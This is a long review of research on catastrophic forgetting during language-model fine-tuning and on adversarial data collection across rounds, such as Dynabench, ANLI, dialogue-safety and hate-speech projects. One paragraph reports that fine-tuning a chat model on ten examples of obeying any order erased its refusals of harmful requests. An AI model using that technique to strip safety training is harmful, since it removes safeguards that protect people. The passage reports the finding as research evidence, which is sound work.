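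The most quoted TRACE result is that the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model fell from 28.8% to 2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the same experiments, the 7-billion version improved from 23.5 to 33.2 on a multilingual question-answering test. The answers in TRACE's arithmetic tasks are numbers without working. A model trained on them may stop writing out its steps, which would lower its GSM8K score even if it could still do the sums. Wang and colleagues preserved much more of the models' ability by adding written reasoning to the training answers, which fits this explanation.

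TRACE is still in use. Its official scoring requires an exact match with the reference text on four of the eight tasks, according to *SAE-FD* (2026). A correct answer with a few extra words scores zero on those tasks, so a change of style can look like a loss of skill.

### What recent post-training does

Harmon and colleagues compared models before and after a single stage of ordinary post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a product. They tested almost 30 combinations of model and training on twelve public benchmarks, mostly using models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before training but incorrectly after it, and corrected for lucky guesses. The next table gives their results for instruction tuning of the Qwen2.5 models, as percentages of all questions. "Known before" is their estimate of how many questions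 the model could answer without luck, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Qwen2.5 size | Newly right | Known before | Newly wrong | Share of known answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 10.5 | 50.2 | 8.5 | 17% |
| 7 billion | 11.0 | 58.6 | 8.2 | 14% |
| 14 billion | 8.9 | 69.7 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 32 billion | 8.2 | 72.3 | 6.7 | 9% |

Larger models forgot less, and every size gained more answers than it lost. The gains were largest in mathematics. Losses were concentrated elsewhere: the 14-billion model lost 23.4% of the questions in a "knowledge" category and 14% in a "culture" category. (The second consists of only two tests, on sports and film recommendations.)

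Harmon and colleagues also found that larger models tended to forget less in most of the other kinds of training they examined. This conflicts with Luo and colleagues' conclusion but fits better with earlier work by Ramasesh and colleagues, who found that larger pretrained networks, of up to about 100 million parameters, were robust to forgetting. The newer result is the better guide to current models because the BLOOMZ models scored so close to chance. But it covers only one stage of training, and the advantage of larger models may not last over ten stages.

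The losses are much smaller than in the 2023 experiments, probably in large part because of the training data. Luo and colleagues trained a model on nothing but headlines, or nothing but simplified text, for 100,000 examples, whereas commercial instruction tuning mixes many kinds of request. Harmon and colleagues found heavier losses when they looked at narrower training. OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics, failed 28.8% of all questions after its predecessor had answered them correctly. That was more than half of the questions the predecessor had got right.

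More training did not always lead to more forgetting among four models that started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One, trained lightly on a small set of reasoning examples, newly failed 7.7% of questions. The other three were trained on far more data and newly failed 8.4%, 12.6% and 17.7%, with the highest rate in a model specialized for code. Harmon and colleagues suggest that a broad mixture of data helps, but they found no single factor that explained these results.

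Some flips in this study are also noise, because the models' answers were sampled with some randomness. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that Harmon and colleagues suspect hardly changed during training, still newly failed 1.3% of questions and newly passed 1.4%. A difference of one percentage point between two models therefore means little.

### Erased, or harder to reach

Harmon and colleagues read the wrong answers and found that the problem was often the format. Some models trained on code put their answers inside Python programs, and others gave a number when the test wanted a letter. Models specialised in code still had the knowledge being tested. They seemed to have forgotten a great deal when the prompt was a plain question, but much less when it began with a few worked examples.

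Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They argue that performance depends on both underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a given kind of task, and they call a loss of task alignment spurious forgetting. To separate the two, they invented 200,000 people with six facts each, such as a birthday and a university. They pretrained a network from scratch on statements about 100,000 of them, trained it to answer questions about the same people, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. In the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

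Zheng and colleagues then took copies of the network from many points in training. They retrained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. One person's birthday doesn't reveal another's, so retraining could not supply the missing answers, and a network that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. The copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and those from the end of training still scored 96%.

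A second test used safety training. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples of obeying any order reduced its rate of refusing harmful requests from 100% to zero, and training it on ten examples of refusals brought the rate back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence because refusing is a single behaviour, and ten examples might teach it to a model that had never learned it. To check this, the test needed a control in which a version of the model without safety training was retrained on the same ten refusals.

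The recovery test needs the same control when it is applied to adversarial rounds. A classifier retrained on half of the sarcastic restaurant reviews can learn a good deal about the other half, so a quick recovery wouldn't prove that the skill had survived. Giving the base model the same short retraining would show whether the model that forgot does better.

Zheng and colleagues also ran TRACE on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Scores on earlier tasks sometimes dropped to zero and then rose again while the model trained on other tasks. BWT doesn't measure these swings, and its value can depend a good deal on which task comes last.

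In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain how a score can recover without any old data. They pretrained a network on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then trained it only on new people. When the new facts overlapped with both old sets, recall of A and B declined slowly. When the new facts overlapped only with B, recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as training on them continued, and then gradually declined again.

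They reproduced this in a small model in which each fact has a key (a vector for the person) and an answer. The keys are

k_i = √α μ + √(1−α) e_i

where μ is a direction common to all people, e_i is specific to one person, and α sets how much the keys have in common. The first layer turns each key into a hidden state, from which the second layer reads the answer. A training step on new facts moves the hidden state of an old fact at a rate of about

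−α × (average gradient over the new facts)

As in the linear models, the gradients interfere through the part of the keys that all facts share. The parts specific to each fact are nearly orthogonal, and their effects mostly cancel out. If all the new answers come from one half of the vocabulary, their gradients point in a similar direction and shift the model's predictions for every old fact towards that half. The correct answers for facts in A lie in the other half, so they no longer rank first overall. Even when accuracy on A is lowest, the model still ranks the right answer first within its half of the vocabulary for most of these facts.

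The recovery depends on normalization, a standard operation that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, the part that distinguishes one person from another shrinks as the common shift grows. This doesn't hurt the new facts at first, because their individual parts point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new people one by one, the shift interferes with the correct answers, so training shrinks it and the old facts reappear. When Palit and colleagues removed normalization, the collapse was permanent. Small changes to individual facts also accumulate throughout training and cause the later erosion, which does not reverse.

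Subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse in a Transformer (the architecture of nearly all language models) trained on the biographies. In a pretrained language model, removing one direction from each weight update brought back old facts, but the model recovered them on its own only when the new people's names gave no clue to their answers. Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right, because fine-tuning can hide knowledge quickly and erase it slowly. It is still uncertain how much of a real model's forgetting is of each kind, since the cleanest evidence comes from invented facts that the network had learned almost perfectly.

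A skill that the model retains but fails to show is as useless to its users as one it has lost. The difference matters for repairing the model and for deciding when to test it. Testing a checkpoint saved when performance was at its lowest makes the damage look more permanent than it is.

### Forgetting in the output layer

Researchers also disagree about where in a network forgetting happens. Zheng and colleagues place it in the bottom layers, nearest the input. Freezing these layers, so that training could not change them, raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) locates the damage in the first few tokens of the answer and claims that retraining the output layers is enough to undo it.

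Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, studied continued pretraining by training models on Korean, computer code or mathematics without any of the original data. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on the original kinds of text. To find the cause, they froze one group of weights at a time and measured how much this reduced forgetting.

Much of the forgetting was in the output embeddings. A language model has one output embedding vector for every token in its vocabulary, and it scores each token by how well that vector matches the model's current internal state. In five stable settings with models up to 1.4 billion parameters, Han and colleagues froze the output weights that received the smallest gradients, which belong mostly to tokens rare in the new text. This removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting without slowing learning of the new text. Freezing input embeddings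 with equally small gradients removed almost none.

The cause is an interaction between the loss and the optimiser. For a token t, the gradient on its output embedding is

(p_t − 1)h if t is the correct next token, and p_t h if it is not

where p_t is the probability the model gives the token and h is its internal state. An English word that never occurs in the Korean text is never correct, so every step pushes its score down. The push is tiny because p_t is tiny. But Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, divides each weight's average gradient by its typical size, so a small gradient that always points the same way produces a full-sized step.

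Adam adds a small constant ε, normally 10⁻⁸, to the divisor. For a weight with a typical gradient of 10⁻⁶, the step is then 99% of full size. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ shrinks it to about 1%. Han and colleagues raised ε for the output layer only, in eight settings with models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. This reduced forgetting by 39.4% to 67.9% in the seven stable configurations, again without harming learning. It did not help a 160-million-parameter model trained at a rate so high that its old abilities collapsed completely.

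They could also predict which new text would cause the most forgetting. For each new corpus, they measured the share of the old text made up of tokens that are rare in the new one. For a 410-million-parameter model, this share was 34% for mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean, and the loss on old text rose by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 respectively. After training on Korean, the probability of the correct token in the old text had therefore roughly halved on average. The ranking was the same in two other models, but the share did not reliably predict how much one model would forget compared with another.

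Repairing the affected embeddings after training recovered less than 5% of what was lost. This seems to conflict with the claim that only the output layers need retraining, but the experiments differ. Han and colleagues edited the embeddings directly and measured loss on general text, not accuracy on one task. Where the forgetting occurred also depended on the data. When they fine-tuned models on English instructions, whose vocabulary was familiar, freezing the whole output layer removed less than 3% of forgetting in the two models with separate input and output embeddings. The feed-forward layers accounted for much more.

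These experiments all used new text corpora, not adversarial rounds. A sentiment classifier has only two outputs, so the same effect could arise there only if nearly all the examples in a batch had the same label. A chatbot retrained on a narrow set of replies seems more likely to show the effect, but Han and colleagues did not test one with adversarially selected data.

### Searching for a harmful sequence

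Studies of language models offer little evidence on how task order affects forgetting. Luo and colleagues used one order in all their experiments, and TRACE normally has a fixed order. *Analytic Subspace Routing* (2025) uses two orders of the TRACE tasks, which is more than many studies use but too few to find a bad order.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *CLDyB*, built a program that searches for sequences of tasks on which continual-learning methods do badly. Each sequence has ten image-classification tasks, and each task is to tell apart 20 new categories from a pool of 2,403 drawn from 26 datasets.

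The search starts again before every task, using the models as they stand at that point. It picks one category at random, then repeatedly adds the category that the current models find hardest to distinguish from those already chosen. Many repetitions give a list of candidate tasks. The program groups the candidates by how well the different models handle them, and samples from every group so that one type of difficulty does not crowd out the rest. Finally, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method better known from game-playing programs, to try out candidates and look one task ahead. Each trial earns a reward equal to

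average forgetting − average accuracy on each task just after learning it

The program selects the task with the best estimated total, trains the models on it, and begins the next search.

On the CLDyB sequences, nine methods averaged 26% lower final accuracy and 9% lower retention of earlier tasks than on random sequences from the same pool. Four of the nine were not used in the search for the CLDyB sequences, and they also did badly. The seven methods with comparable results on two standard benchmarks had final accuracies of 68% to 93% on CIFAR-100 and 55% to 78% on ImageNet-R, but only 42% to 63% on the CLDyB sequences.

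The 26% includes more than forgetting, because the program chooses which tasks to include as well as their order, and the reward also favours tasks that the models cannot learn well in the first place. The 9% drop in retention is a closer measure of the damage to earlier skills.

Chen and colleagues also ran the search against one method at a time and found that the methods had different weaknesses. Two methods that store and reuse old examples did worst on sequences of similar tasks. For two others, one that averages weights over time and one that restricts changes to them, the search tended to choose dissimilar tasks. Always picking the task most similar to earlier ones produced easier sequences than the full search did. These results may partly explain why studies disagree about similarity. The studies also measure similarity differently. Han and colleagues counted shared vocabulary, while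 Chen and colleagues compared the models' internal features.

Of the experiments on pretrained models described here, CLDyB comes closest to an adversary choosing the order of training, because it chooses each new task based on the current state of the model. But CLDyB directly rewards forgetting, while an annotator trying to fool a classifier sees only its current mistakes and has no reason to care which old skills the next retraining will damage. Annotators also write new examples, while CLDyB can only choose among existing categories with settled labels.

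## What adversarially chosen examples do to the training data

Annotators write the new examples, so they decide what the next batch of training data contains. If the batch leaves out a skill, a model trained only on that batch may lack the skill because it never learned it, rather than because it forgot it.

The experiments described below date from 2019 to 2021. Most used BERT and RoBERTa, pretrained language models with at most a few hundred million parameters, which developers fine-tuned for one task at a time. The scores are out of date, but the math of how adversarial selection changes the training data applies to models of any size.

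### How selection changes the mix

Suppose that reviews come in several kinds and that kind k makes up a share p_k of ordinary reviews. If the model gets a fraction e_k of that kind wrong, the share of kind k among all its errors is

q_k = p_k e_k / Σ_j p_j e_j

A classifier that mislabels 2% of plain restaurant reviews and 60% of sarcastic ones would make 18 errors on 900 plain reviews and 60 on 100 sarcastic ones, so a batch made from its errors would be 77% sarcastic. If retraining lowered the error rate on sarcastic reviews to 10% but raised the rate on plain ones to 5%, the classifier would make 10 errors on the sarcastic reviews and 45 on the plain ones, and the next batch would be 82% plain. Total errors would fall from 78 to 55, but the make-up of the new training data would reverse in one round. A kind of review that the model always gets right would appear in neither batch, however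 common it is.

The formula assumes that errors come from an ordinary stream of reviews. Annotators can skew the mix further, because they notice what fools the model and repeat it. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) describes the hate-speech rounds that Dynabench later reported. In the second round, annotators kept entering the same sentence with only the target group changed, partly to raise the model's error rate, and the organisers had to ban such templates.

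In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages, either to fool a model or with no model present. Among 1,130 questions written with no model present, 148 began with "when", compared with 103 in an equally large sample of attempts to fool BERT and 50 in a sample of successful attempts. Questions beginning with "who" fell from 220 to 182 and 159, while "what" questions rose from 416 to 492 and 587. Kaushik and colleagues think the likely reason is that BERT was good at questions about dates and people, so workers asked about them less often. Because workers were assigned at random, the difference is due to the model's presence rather than to differences between the workers.

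Selection can also reverse which label a cue predicts. Suppose a classifier labels every review containing "wonderful" as positive and is right 95 times out of 100. A batch of its errors would include only the five negative reviews, so "wonderful" would always mark a negative review in that batch. A model trained on this batch alone would learn to label reviews containing "wonderful" as negative.

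One defence is to pair each example with a slightly edited copy that has the opposite label. From the second round on, half of the data Vidgen and colleagues collected came from such edits. Annotators turned an insult into praise, for instance, or changed its target from an ethnic group to the local council. They made these edits without seeing the model's predictions, so this half of the data depended less on the model's mistakes.

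### How much the data depend on the model under attack

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) collected questions written to fool three models: BERT, RoBERTa and BiDAF, an older network without their broad pretraining. An annotator read a passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer, and tried again until the model got one wrong. By construction, each model gave no exact answers on the set collected against it.

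The team then retrained each model on the same data with a different random seed. The new BERT correctly answered 19.7% of the questions the old one had got wrong, the new RoBERTa 15.7% and the new BiDAF 10.7%. Up to a fifth of the failures were therefore specific to one training run rather than to that type of model. These results directly measure, on adversarial data, the selection effect that the repeated ImageNet runs suggested.

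Other weaknesses are common to a whole family of models. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had annotators attack BERT in the first round of a natural language inference project and RoBERTa in the second and third. After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa scored 44.4% on the third-round test set. BERT scored between 43.5% and 46.1%, depending on the training mix, although it was about five points worse than RoBERTa on an ordinary test. XLNet, which annotators never attacked, scored 48.3%.

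Still, much of what a model learns from these examples is useful against other attacks. Bartolo and colleagues tested RoBERTa on questions that had fooled RoBERTa. It scored 39.9 after training on questions that had fooled the much weaker BiDAF, 41.0 after training on questions that had fooled RoBERTa, and 22.1 after training on ordinary questions. Old batches can therefore remain useful after a team replaces the model, which is one reason to keep them.

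### The objection about lost coverage

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object to building test sets from a model's failures. They argue that a benchmark should cover the full range of language its task involves. Selecting failures can systematically leave out of the benchmark skills that the task requires but the attacked model has already mastered. They call this selection mode-seeking rather than mass-covering, meaning it concentrates on a few regions of failure instead of covering the whole task.

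Bowman and Dahl also worry about incentives, because a new model can top the leaderboard by making different mistakes from the attacked model, without making fewer. The test set contains no examples of the new mistakes. The reseeded BERT, for example, gained nearly 20 points from a different seed alone. They would prefer a conventional benchmark for regular testing, perhaps with occasional competitions in which people measure how hard it is to fool each of several systems.

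This objection is about test sets and only partly applies to training data. Developers cannot use a test set without easy cases to find out whether a model fails on them, but a training batch without easy cases does harm only if the model sees none elsewhere. Developers can mix the batch with ordinary data or keep the attempts that failed to fool the model. Nie and colleagues did both. In their third round, the model gave the writer's intended answer on more than 80% of examples, and those examples also went into the training set. Only the development and test sets consisted entirely of confirmed errors.

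Another reply is that if a model starts to fail at a neglected skill, e_k rises in the formula above, and annotators begin to find those failures again in further rounds. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* that many rounds can together cover most of a task, because annotators have to invent new kinds of examples once the old kinds stop fooling the model.

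This reply works if the team keeps all earlier batches, because each round then adds to the coverage. If the team trains only on the newest batch, the same mechanism produces the cycle between sarcasm and sincere raves. In both cases, annotators return to a skill only after it has got worse, so the reply is weaker when even a temporary loss would be harmful.

### Evidence from a single round

Bartolo and colleagues gathered 10,000 training questions against each of their three models and compared them with 10,000 ordinary questions from the standard dataset SQuAD about the same passages. The next table shows RoBERTa's F1 scores, which give partial credit when the model's answer overlaps with the annotator's.

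| RoBERTa trained on | Ordinary questions | Questions that fooled BiDAF | Questions that fooled BERT | Questions that fooled RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| 10,000 that fooled BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| 10,000 that fooled BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 that fooled RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |
| All of SQuAD (87,599) | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
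| All of SQuAD and 10,000 that fooled RoBERTa | 86.5 | 70.6 | 59.5 | 45.9 |

Training only on adversarial questions lowered the score on ordinary ones, and the drop was larger when the attacked model was stronger. As a model improves, the questions it still gets wrong look less like ordinary ones, so the problem may get worse in later rounds. Adding the full SQuAD data to the training set removed the drop and kept the gains on difficult questions. That mixture contained almost nine ordinary questions for every adversarial one, and these results do not show how few ordinary questions would have been enough.

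BiDAF, the weakest model, fared much worse. It scored 54.3 on ordinary questions after training on 10,000 of them, but only about 20 after training on any of the adversarial sets. It didn't learn to answer the adversarial questions either. This looks like a lack of capacity, since BERT and RoBERTa learned from the same examples.

Each model in the upper four rows was fine-tuned on only one kind of question, so none of these losses is forgetting. The three collections were also separate attacks on three different models, not successive rounds against the same model.

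The randomised study is a stricter test of the value of adversarial data. Kaushik and colleagues collected about 50,000 questions from each of three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA (a similar model), and the third wrote ordinary questions. For each passage, the researchers took the questions that had fooled the model, the same number of attempts chosen at random whether or not they succeeded, and the same number of ordinary questions. The resulting training sets were the same size and covered the same passages. The table shows the percentage of questions RoBERTa answered exactly right after training on each of the three sets from the BERT comparison.

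| Test set | Successful attacks on BERT | Random attempts on BERT | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that fooled RoBERTa in *Beat the AI* | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| DROP (partly arithmetic) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA (news articles) | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| SearchQA (quiz questions) | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |

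The adversarial data helped on the first two test sets, whose makers had also used a model to remove easy questions. On the others, ordinary data was better. The pattern was stronger for BERT, which did significantly better with ordinary data on nine of 12 outside test sets, and by more than ten points on six of them. On BioASQ, it gave exact answers to 35.1% of questions after training on ordinary data and to 23.5% after training on successful attacks.

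Models trained on random attempts did better than models trained on successful attacks on all the outside sets in the table. Some of the damage therefore comes from discarding failed attempts. Keeping them takes little extra work because annotators have already written the questions, although somebody still has to check the labels.

Kaushik and colleagues also added each set to 23,100 older questions. Adding successful attacks barely changed RoBERTa's score on a test set matching the older questions (73.5% to 72.6%), but lowered its score on ten of the 12 outside sets. On SearchQA, it fell from 39.7% to 28.2%. Adding ordinary questions instead lowered the score on only four sets. BERT, by contrast, improved on ten of the 12 sets even with successful attacks. The scores for the older questions alone come without a margin of error, so small differences from them mean little. For both models,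 adding ordinary questions gave better results than adding successful attacks on every outside set except DROP.

Mixing in old data protected the skills that data covered, but did not reliably protect skills that neither the old nor the new data covered. A cross-round table would not show such a loss if it tested only on the kinds of data used for training.

### Evidence from several rounds

Three projects repeated the attack on retrained models and published enough scores to compare models across rounds in a table. All three added new examples to the earlier training data, and their descriptions suggest that they restarted from a pretrained model each time. Their tables could reveal a lost skill, but none of the projects tried the riskiest procedure, which is to keep training the latest model on new examples only, so their results cannot show how much forgetting it would have caused.

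In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) trained a BERT classifier to detect offensive messages, using comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. In each of three rounds, crowdworkers then wrote 1,000 offensive messages that the classifier marked as safe. From the second round on, each message had to fool both the original model and the latest one. The team added nine safe messages from ordinary conversations for every offensive one. Scores in the table are F1 on the offensive class, which combines the share of offensive messages that the model flags with the share of flagged messages that are offensive.

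| | Wikipedia comments | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 81.3 | 71.8 | 0 | 32.1 |
| After round 2 | 78.9 | 79.0 | 64.4 | 0 |
| After round 3 | 78.0 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 |

The models that score zero do so by design, because the messages were chosen to fool them. Over the three adversarial sets, backward transfer is about +2, with a gain of 6.4 points on the first set and a loss of 2.3 on the second. The gains from separate rounds mostly accumulated.

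The score on Wikipedia comments fell in every round, by 5.3 points in total, even though those comments stayed in the training data. Dinan and colleagues also trained a series of models on the same number of offensive messages, written by workers who were not trying to fool a model, and the last of these models lost only 1.2 points. On Wikipedia, the adversarially trained model caught more offensive comments than the original (86% against 82%), but the share of comments it flagged that were actually offensive fell from 85% to 71%.

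One-sided selection may explain this. Workers looked only for offensive messages that seemed safe, not for safe messages that seemed offensive, so the new data mostly pushed the model towards labelling messages offensive. Dinan and colleagues also used adversarial validation data to set the model's final threshold. Part of the loss on Wikipedia may therefore come from the threshold, which is much easier to fix than a lost ability.

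Selection forced the round 2 model's score on the round 3 attacks to zero, so almost any other model would have beaten it. The round 1 model's score of 32.1 is therefore weaker evidence of a returning weakness than it would normally be. To show that a weakness had returned, the team would have had to compare the round 1 model with a copy of the round 2 model trained with a different random seed.

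Nie and colleagues ran their three rounds on a larger scale, ending with about 163,000 training examples. Annotators received a passage and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis (a sentence to judge against the passage) that the model would get wrong. The passages came from Wikipedia at first, and the third round added news, fiction and other genres. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy as the training data grew. The last two columns show results on ordinary test sets. Random guessing would score 33% on each adversarial test set.

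| RoBERTa trained on | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 92.7 | 90.6 |
| and round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 92.8 | 90.9 |
| and rounds 1–2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 92.9 | 91.0 |
| and rounds 1–3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |

Scores on earlier rounds kept rising, for a backward transfer of about +5, and the ordinary scores stayed level. BERT's accuracy on MNLI slipped slightly, from 86.7% to 85.6% over the three rounds, while its backward transfer was about +8. As in the question-answering experiments, including ordinary data in training largely preserved the ordinary scores. When Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the adversarial rounds alone, it scored only 83.5% on SNLI and 86.3% on MNLI.

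Some of the apparent progress may be shallow. A version of RoBERTa given only the hypothesis, without the passage, scored 46.3% on the second round and 42.8% on the third after training on all the data. The full model did only two or three points better, which Nie and colleagues attribute to very hard test sets. But a model trained only on ordinary hypotheses scored about 30% on these rounds, so the hypothesis-only model must have learned something from the adversarial batches about how annotators word their sentences. Backward transfer does not distinguish this kind of learning from better inference.

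The project also changed its target from BERT to RoBERTa after the first round, and its passages before the third. Annotators' tactics changed too. Inferences about numbers made up 38% of the examples in round 1, 32% in round 2, and 10% or 17% in round 3 (the paper gives both figures). These changes make it hard to say whether a weakness would have returned if the attacks had stayed the same. Nie and colleagues leave open how to overcome catastrophic forgetting and how to update a model without training a new one from scratch each time.

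The next table comes from the hate-speech project. Annotators attacked each numbered RoBERTa model in the round of the same number, so model 4 had trained on rounds 1 to 3. The last row shows a model trained on round 4 alone. Scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless entries.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (older datasets) | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
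| Model 2 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Model 3 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Model 4 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| Round 4 only | 72.3 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 69.6 |

Model 4 did best of the four attacked models on every round except the third, where model 3 beat it by about one point without having trained on any third-round data. Vidgen and colleagues had given some rounds extra weight in these models' training data, repeating the second round's data a hundred times. They also trained a series of models on unweighted cumulative data. The last of these, trained on all four rounds, scored 1.5 to 3.2 points higher on each of the first three rounds' sets than the first model in the series to train on that round, so backward transfer was about +2.3.

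A model trained on the newest round alone scored 72.3 on round 1, almost 20 points below model 4, because its training data included nothing from round 1. It did worse than models 3 and 4 even on its own round's test set, where about half of the entries came from annotators whose writing was not in any training data.

The one temporary loss came with model 2, which scored about three points lower than model 1 on the third round's test set. Model 3 more than made up for it. No one had chosen those entries to fool model 2, so selection does not explain the drop. On HateCheck, a separate collection of test cases, model 2 also labelled only 67% of the harmless entries correctly, fewer than model 1. The first round's data may be the cause, since it was 65% hateful and the team repeated it five times in the training mix. Later rounds had equal numbers of hateful and harmless entries, and model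 4 got 93% of the harmless HateCheck entries right.

Vidgen and colleagues did not include the 470,000 older statements among the test sets in their table, so the table can show a loss on earlier adversarial rounds but not on the data the project started with. In Dinan and colleagues' project, the largest loss was on the starting data.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Three or four rounds are too few to judge the claim that adversarial data covers a task in the long run. Wallace and colleagues were able to run 20 rounds of about one day each by limiting the task to ten passages from old books, on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday. Given a passage, a model had to decide whether a hypothesis definitely followed from it.

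The study compared three ways of collecting data, with different workers for each. One group wrote hypotheses without a model, a second tried to fool a static model that stayed the same throughout, and a third tried to fool a dynamic model that the team updated after every round. In each round, workers wrote 550 hypotheses per method, ten at a time about one passage. They earned a bonus for each confirmed success against a model. At least three other people checked every label, and around 7,000 hypotheses per method survived.

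All three methods started from the same RoBERTa model, already trained on large ordinary inference datasets. The team updated the dynamic model by continuing to train it on everything collected so far. For the final comparison, they went back to the starting model and trained it on data from the first round, then the first two rounds, and so on up to 20 rounds, with five random seeds each.

For the main test set, researchers wrote about 1,000 hypotheses on the same ten passages without using a model. Ordinary data gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds, but its gains soon levelled off, while the dynamic data kept improving accuracy. After 20 rounds, the model trained on dynamic data reached 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for the latter. The model trained on static data scored between the two, and people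 scored 93.2%. A dynamic example cost roughly twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues still consider it better value because ordinary data had stopped producing much improvement.

This may explain why the single-round studies were discouraging. An early batch concentrates on a few weaknesses, and it takes many batches to cover the rest of the task. The dynamic hypotheses used a larger vocabulary than the ordinary ones and resembled each other less. Their grammar also became more complex over the rounds. The static hypotheses resembled each other slightly more than the ordinary ones. Bowman and Dahl's worry about narrow data therefore applies more to a fixed target than to one that keeps changing.

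The benefit did not extend beyond the ten passages. On two outside inference tests, models from all three methods did about as well as the starting model. With around 700 training examples per passage, the study nearly exhausted a tiny task, and covering inference in general could take vastly more rounds. Three of the study's researchers also wrote most of the main test set and meant it to be challenging, so the test could favour challenging training data.

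The outside tests provide some evidence about forgetting. The team apparently did not mix the original datasets back in, since the description of the training mentions only the newly collected hypotheses. But 20 rounds of data about ten passages caused no visible loss of general inference skill. This is encouraging, though 7,000 examples are few compared with the starting model's earlier training, and the team fine-tuned the final models on all of them in one run instead of 20 successive ones.

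Wallace and colleagues did not report scores by round, so their results do not show whether the model forgot individual rounds. They held out 50 hypotheses from every round but pooled them, and the average could have risen even if a weakness that the team fixed in round 5 returned in round 12. A full cross-round table would not have settled the question either, because a score near 84% on 50 examples has a standard error of about five points. Grouping the held-out examples into blocks of five rounds would have reduced the error to about 2.3 points.

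## Why progress can stall even when earlier data are kept

The projects that ran several rounds kept their earlier data, and most of their gains accumulated. However, *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) proves that keeping the data does not guarantee such progress. In the worst case, models can keep making the same mistakes for any number of rounds, even if the developers never discard an example. The argument does not depend on new training overwriting old weights, so it applies equally to a team that restarts from the base model in every round.

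### A mathematical model of the rounds

Shirali and colleagues work with probability distributions instead of finite datasets. The target distribution covers every case that matters, and the starting distribution stands for the ordinary data that a team begins with. A learner fits the first model to the starting distribution. Annotators then return the distribution of that model's errors, meaning all the target cases it gets wrong, in the proportions in which they occur in the target. The developers mix this batch with the starting data, the learner fits a second model to the mixture, and the annotators return the second model's errors. If all components have equal weight, model n trains on the mixture

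M_n = (1/n) (D₀ + B₁ + B₂ + … + B_(n−1))

where D₀ is the starting distribution and B_i is the batch of errors from model i.

The learner has an error tolerance ε. On any mixture, it produces a model whose error rate is at most ε above the lowest that a model of its kind could achieve. Except in their theorem on label noise, Shirali and colleagues assume that some such model gets every case right, so the learner's error rate is at most ε. With ε = 5%, the first model may get 5% of the starting distribution wrong. Further rounds are meant to bring the error far below ε, because the remaining errors may include cases that matter a great deal in use.

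These assumptions are generous, since real annotators find only some of a model's errors and write a few hundred or a few thousand examples, not a whole distribution. Progress that depends on ideal annotators may therefore not occur in practice. The obstacles probably do apply in practice, because even ideal annotators can't remove them.

### A learner that never repeats a mistake

Suppose first that ε is zero. The second model then makes no errors on its mixture, which includes everything the first model got wrong. The third model makes no errors on anything that either of the first two got wrong, and so on, so no two models share a mistake. A majority vote of three models is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong about the same case, so the vote is always right.

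The result for single models is weaker. Each model with an error rate above α adds more than a fraction α of the target distribution to the cases that all later models must get right. This can happen at most 1/α times before the whole target is covered, so at most 20 models in the sequence can have an error rate above 5%. The proof does not establish when those 20 will appear, so the newest model could be one of them. A model picked at random from the first 200 therefore has at least a 90% chance of an error rate of 5% or less.

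### Three rounds with an imperfect learner

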